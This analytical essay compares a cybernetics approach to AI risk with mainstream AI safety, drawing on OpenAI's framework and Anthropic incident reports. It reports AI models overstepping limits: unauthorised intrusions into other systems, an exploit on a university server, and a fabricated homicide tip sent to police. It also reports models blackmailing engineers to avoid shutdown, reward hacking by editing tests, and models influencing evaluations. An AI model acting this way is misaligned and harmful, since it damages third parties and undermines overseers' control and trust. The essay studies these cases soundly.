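Coggins and colleagues conclude that the public cannot rely on AI developers' self-regulation to avoid harm from advanced AI. They mention the Australian Public Service, which increasingly uses Microsoft 365 Copilot, a product built on OpenAI's models. A weakness in OpenAI's policy can therefore affect a government that had no part in writing it. The researchers add that even if OpenAI behaved perfectly, another developer could still release something dangerous.

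That last argument is sound, and it doesn't depend on the coding. The team acknowledges that the coding covers only one document from one company. The team also analysed only three parties inside OpenAI, leaving out other developers and regulators, and did not systematically study how the policy interacts with its material, geopolitical and regulatory environments. This last omission is striking because Daniell, a co-author, argues for cybernetics on the grounds that many harms arise in such interactions. The paper is a close reading of the policy, but Daniell's own approach would also require observing what happened when OpenAI had to use it.

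### The policy in use

An unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a different model, Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

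According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold and expanded its monitoring, which it estimated used about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Some Astra training and evaluation continued under the new controls.

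On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra met the Critical threshold. Two days later, it released the model to the public with strengthened protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

The policy seems to have changed what OpenAI did, at considerable cost, which is evidence against the idea that it is only a PDF. How much of the change was due to the policy is uncertain, because OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face breach. The "halt" clause never produced a complete halt. OpenAI decided when Astra had crossed the threshold and when the safeguards were good enough, so it could continue some of the work without clearly breaking its own rule. This supports the team's view that OpenAI can get around the policy.

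OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026 it was still promising a revision, and its 1 September post linked to the April 2025 version. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that most of the document dated from 2023.

The chief executive's control over resources has also become a current concern. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). There has been some progress on independence. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, all outside organisations, assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The 2025 policy had promised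 outside testing only where OpenAI judged it warranted and feasible.

### When the law requires a framework

Since the study, publishing a safety framework has stopped being purely voluntary. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish one and follow it. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who can sign a code of practice as a way to meet them. If regulators enforce these rules, a published promise comes much closer to a *demand*.

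OpenAI responded with a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework. It also restores manipulation as a risk category, though OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and has set no risk tiers for it. OpenAI commits to reporting safety incidents to the authorities where the law requires it, reassessing the framework every year, and publishing material changes, with reasons, within 30 days.

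These commitments answer some of the study's criticisms, especially on scope. They do not change the chief executive's final say over releases, because OpenAI refers readers back to the Preparedness Framework for details of who makes those decisions.

OpenAI has named the new document, rather than the Preparedness Framework, as its framework under California's law. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. A law that holds companies to what they publish may give them a reason to put their strongest promises in other documents. The Preparedness Framework includes an instruction to "halt further development", but the new document has no equivalent.

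## How her view compares with mainstream AI safety

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes out of AI safety, a field with its own account of what could go wrong with advanced AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) sets out that account, grouping the risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Over 100 experts contributed to the report, and representatives of 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU advised on it.

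Misuse depends on dangerous capabilities, such as being able to help someone plan a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Malfunctions include invented facts, faulty code and misleading medical advice. They also include loss of control, which is still hypothetical. ASIS, an association of security professionals, summarises it as at least one AI system operating beyond anyone's control. Effects on jobs and threats to human autonomy count as systemic risks, according to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

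Many researchers expect loss of control, if it happens, to begin with misaligned goals. Developers shape a model's goals indirectly, by training it with rewards for outputs that score well, and the model may learn to pursue the score instead of what the developers wanted. For example, a coding model that earns rewards for passing tests may learn to edit the tests.

Developers respond mostly by working on the AI model itself. They train it to shape its behavior, run evaluations to test what it can and will do, and use interpretability research to examine its internal computations. They also add safeguards such as filters and monitoring. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy's account of the 2026 report, no combination of current methods eliminates all failures.

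Developers combine several safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring because any one can fail, according to the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). They call this defence-in-depth. If three safeguards each miss one attack in ten, and they fail independently, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. If all three depend on the same mistaken assumption, one attack in ten could get past them all.

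Shared assumptions do fail, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows. It covers four cases in which Claude, the company's AI model, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left Claude connected to the open internet. As is standard for such tests, the models were also running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic includes in released versions. That is reasonable if the test is sealed off, but the mistake meant that neither protection was in place.

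### Whole systems within AI safety

That mistake was in how people had set up a test, and AI safety researchers do study such failures. Some of their methods come from system-safety engineering, which is older than today's AI. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control across a whole organisation. Her method involves asking questions familiar to cyberneticians, such as who controls each hazard, what they can do about it and what feedback they are missing.

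*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists system safety and downstream impact as subjects for assessment, as well as loss of control. According to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, Bengio and colleagues conclude that layered safeguards will have to be combined with stronger institutions and better tools for detecting problems.

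The argument closest to Daniell's is in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), where Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could lose influence over their future without any AI seizing power. Governments need citizens' taxes and labour, and companies need workers and customers, which gives ordinary people some leverage. If AI does most of the work, governments and companies have less reason to listen to ordinary people, who are then less able to resist further replacement. This positive feedback could happen even if every model did exactly what its owner asked.

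AI safety already includes whole-system governance, which means managing AI risk through the organisations, rules, infrastructure and users around a model as well as the model itself. Daniell differs from the field more in where she starts and which risks she discusses.

### The risks Daniell names

At the World Economic Forum's 2025 meeting in Tianjin, Daniell said a recent Forum report listed misinformation as one of the largest risks. According to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Convergence, trust, technology and cybernetics at the World Economic Forum*, she saw promise in several new technologies that affect whether "we can trust and verify the kinds of information we're seeing". One was generative watermarking, which embeds invisible markers in AI-made text, images, audio and video.

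Watermarking is an example of a technique that needs institutions. Developers have to add the marks, platforms have to check for them, and readers have to know what they mean. A mark can show that a picture came from an AI system, but not that it is misleading, and a lie typed by a person has no mark.

A year later, in Dalian, Daniell picked out world models, a type of AI that learns by building internal simulations of the world. She said working out what they could mean was "going to keep me up at night". World models could help robots cope with unfamiliar places and work alongside people. ANU quotes her as seeing "enormous opportunity" in this but also "considerable risk", because companies, communities and governments had not fully thought it through.

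Daniell did not describe a particular accident. One possible example is a hospital robot trained in simulated corridors where everyone steps aside, which then meets a patient who can't. An evaluator would test the robot with slow-moving people. Daniell's approach would also involve asking who designed the simulation and whether any patients or nurses had seen it.

Neither set of remarks mentions alignment, loss of control or human extinction. She was discussing lists of ten emerging technologies, so the omission doesn't show that she thinks these risks are small. The study of OpenAI's policy that she co-authored did include AI pursuing its own goals, but as one of 24 categories taken from someone else's catalogue, so it doesn't show how much weight she gives that risk.

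### Four points of comparison

This comparison takes Daniell's views from her comments on water, boards, bias and emerging technology, none of which she made in reply to AI safety researchers.

| | Mainstream AI safety | Daniell |
|---|---|---|
| What is to be made safe | Mainly the model and the safeguards around it | AI together with the people, institutions and environment around it |
| Which harms count | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control above all, but also unreliability and social disruption | Misinformation, bias, damage to health, and the use of energy, water and labour |
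| Who must act | Developers first, then governments and outside testers | Boards, communities and governments as well as developers |
| What counts as evidence | Tests, controlled experiments and inspection of the model's internals | Case studies, practitioners' experience and effects on the wider system |

The difference over harms matters most, because attention and money are limited. AI safety researchers have a good reason to put catastrophes first, which a cybernetician should appreciate. Feedback corrects an error only after it has appeared, and a society that lost control of its AI might not get to try again, so people need to act on such risks before there is an error to measure. Daniell's scenario exercises for boards are one way to do this, though an organisation could expect to survive her examples, such as cyberattacks and extreme weather.

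The evidence from mainstream AI safety and from Daniell's work has complementary strengths. Laboratory tests can isolate what a model does, but CADE reports that pre-release tests do not always predict how it will behave in the real world. Daniell's case studies take place in real organisations but lack comparison groups.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026 a Claude model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The tip is one of the cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026.

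The model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had been told to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Its instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive. But according to Anthropic, they "did not rule out form submissions" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). On a page about the murder, the model filled in the police tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description", although the website gave no description. It asked the police to get in touch but left the contact fields empty.

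The tip went to spam and never reached the staff who vet tips. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, though Anthropic says it told them on 8 October. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. By the police's dates, the delay was 81 days, 72 of which passed before Anthropic discovered the tip.

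On a model-level reading, the model showed poor judgement. A person with the same instructions would probably realise that they shouldn't submit sample text to a murder tip line. Anthropic said that Claude "appears to have only been producing example content" and was not trying to mislead anyone. It attributes most of the cases in its report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. That doesn't explain the tip, because no restriction was blocking the model. The remedy on this reading is to train models to recognise when a form has real consequences, and to test whether they do. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic is changing its training to make further misbehaviour less likely.

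A whole-system reading of the incident applies Daniell's approach but is not her own analysis. It starts with the decision to run the test on randomly chosen live pages, some of which were bound to have forms that mattered. The instructions listed banned actions, so any action their author forgot was allowed. A list of permitted actions would have been safer, because any action left off it would have been forbidden.

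This reading also helps explain the delay. Steen, Timan and colleagues (2024) draw on cybernetics in *We need better images of AI and better conversations about AI* to argue that feedback has to reach the right people at the right moment in a form they can act on. The spam filter protected detectives from the false tip, but it also meant nobody in the police department knew there was something to complain about. Even if a detective had read the tip, the empty contact fields would have left no way to reply. Anthropic's own checks were the only working source of feedback, and they took ten weeks.

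The remedies here are to run such tests on offline copies of websites, review whatever the model submits within a day or so, and set a deadline for telling anyone affected. Anthropic has done part of this by shutting down the process that produced the tip, adding a validation step for future tests, and turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, said the disclosures showed the need for independent verification. An earlier discovery lends that view some support. Anthropic found the fourth of its cybersecurity incidents while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside evaluator.

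Either kind of remedy could have prevented the false tip. Taking the test offline is quicker and more certain, and researchers would still have seen what the model did. However, it would not protect customers who use the same model on the live internet. Better training would protect them too, but it would not have helped Anthropic notice a false tip sooner.

Another case in Anthropic's report fits the model-level reading better. Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university-hosted tool it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a script on the university's server that would return any file, used it to read the script's code, found a flaw there and ran commands on the server. Even if the university repairs its script, nobody can repair every weak server on the internet, so it matters a great deal whether the model will stop when it meets an obstacle.

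### Shaping and checking a model's goals

An AI safety researcher could object that good institutions cannot steer a model whose goals they can neither shape nor check. In cybernetic terms, steering requires an accurate sensor and a working control. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, the test is a faulty sensor, and having more committees review the results won't fix it.

A defender of Daniell could reply that institutions can also control a model without understanding its goals, by keeping it off the internet, restricting who uses it or refusing to release it. OpenAI's pauses over Astra were controls of this kind. But somebody still has to check the model to know when such controls are needed, and it is hard to hold a model back for long while rivals sell similar ones. These controls can allow more time for model-level research, but they can't replace it.

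That research has had some success. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked on a problem Anthropic had found the year before. In fictional dilemmas, AI models from several companies sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on that test, according to Anthropic's shorter post, *Teaching Claude why*.

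In experiments on older Claude models, researchers trained directly on cases like those in a test for misbehaviour. This improved the test results but not the results of separate audits. Training worked better on examples in which the model advised a user facing a dilemma, such as whether to reach a reasonable goal by evading oversight. The model's own misbehaviour on the test then fell to about zero, although it had practised a different task. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

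This is good evidence that developers can shape how a model behaves in situations it has not trained on, which no change to a company's board could do, but weaker evidence that they can check the result. In July 2026, Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog published new case studies in which models still acted against their users' instructions, for example to protect another model or influence an evaluation. In later work on automating alignment training, Anthropic also cautioned that such evaluations "are only proxies for real-world misalignment".

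The Philadelphia tip illustrates the gap. Haiku 4.5, which sent it, was also the first model to get a perfect score on the blackmail test. These facts are consistent because the test measured whether a model would knowingly harm someone for its own ends, and Haiku seems not to have been trying to harm anyone.

### Well-behaved models in badly run systems

One objection to model-level work is that a well-behaved model can still do harm in a badly run system. Steen and colleagues, who work at the Dutch research organisation TNO, often hear claims such as "this algorithm is 98% accurate". They reply that many assumptions have to hold before that figure means anything.

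Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to check 10,000 claims, of which 100 are fraudulent, and the model correctly classifies 98% of each kind. It catches 98 of the fraudulent claims. It also flags 2% of the 9,900 honest claims, or 198 people, so about two-thirds of those it flags have done nothing wrong. If a flag means that an official takes a second look, the mistakes take up some staff time. If the agency uses the same model but stops payments at once and takes six months to hear appeals, 198 honest people may be unable to pay their rent.

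Better training could reduce the 198, but it would not shorten the appeals. Alignment researchers can reply that good behaviour includes reporting problems, and that a well-trained model could warn the agency that most of the people it flags are probably innocent. This warning would be useful if the model has access to the outcomes of appeals and an official with the authority to restart payments sees the warning.
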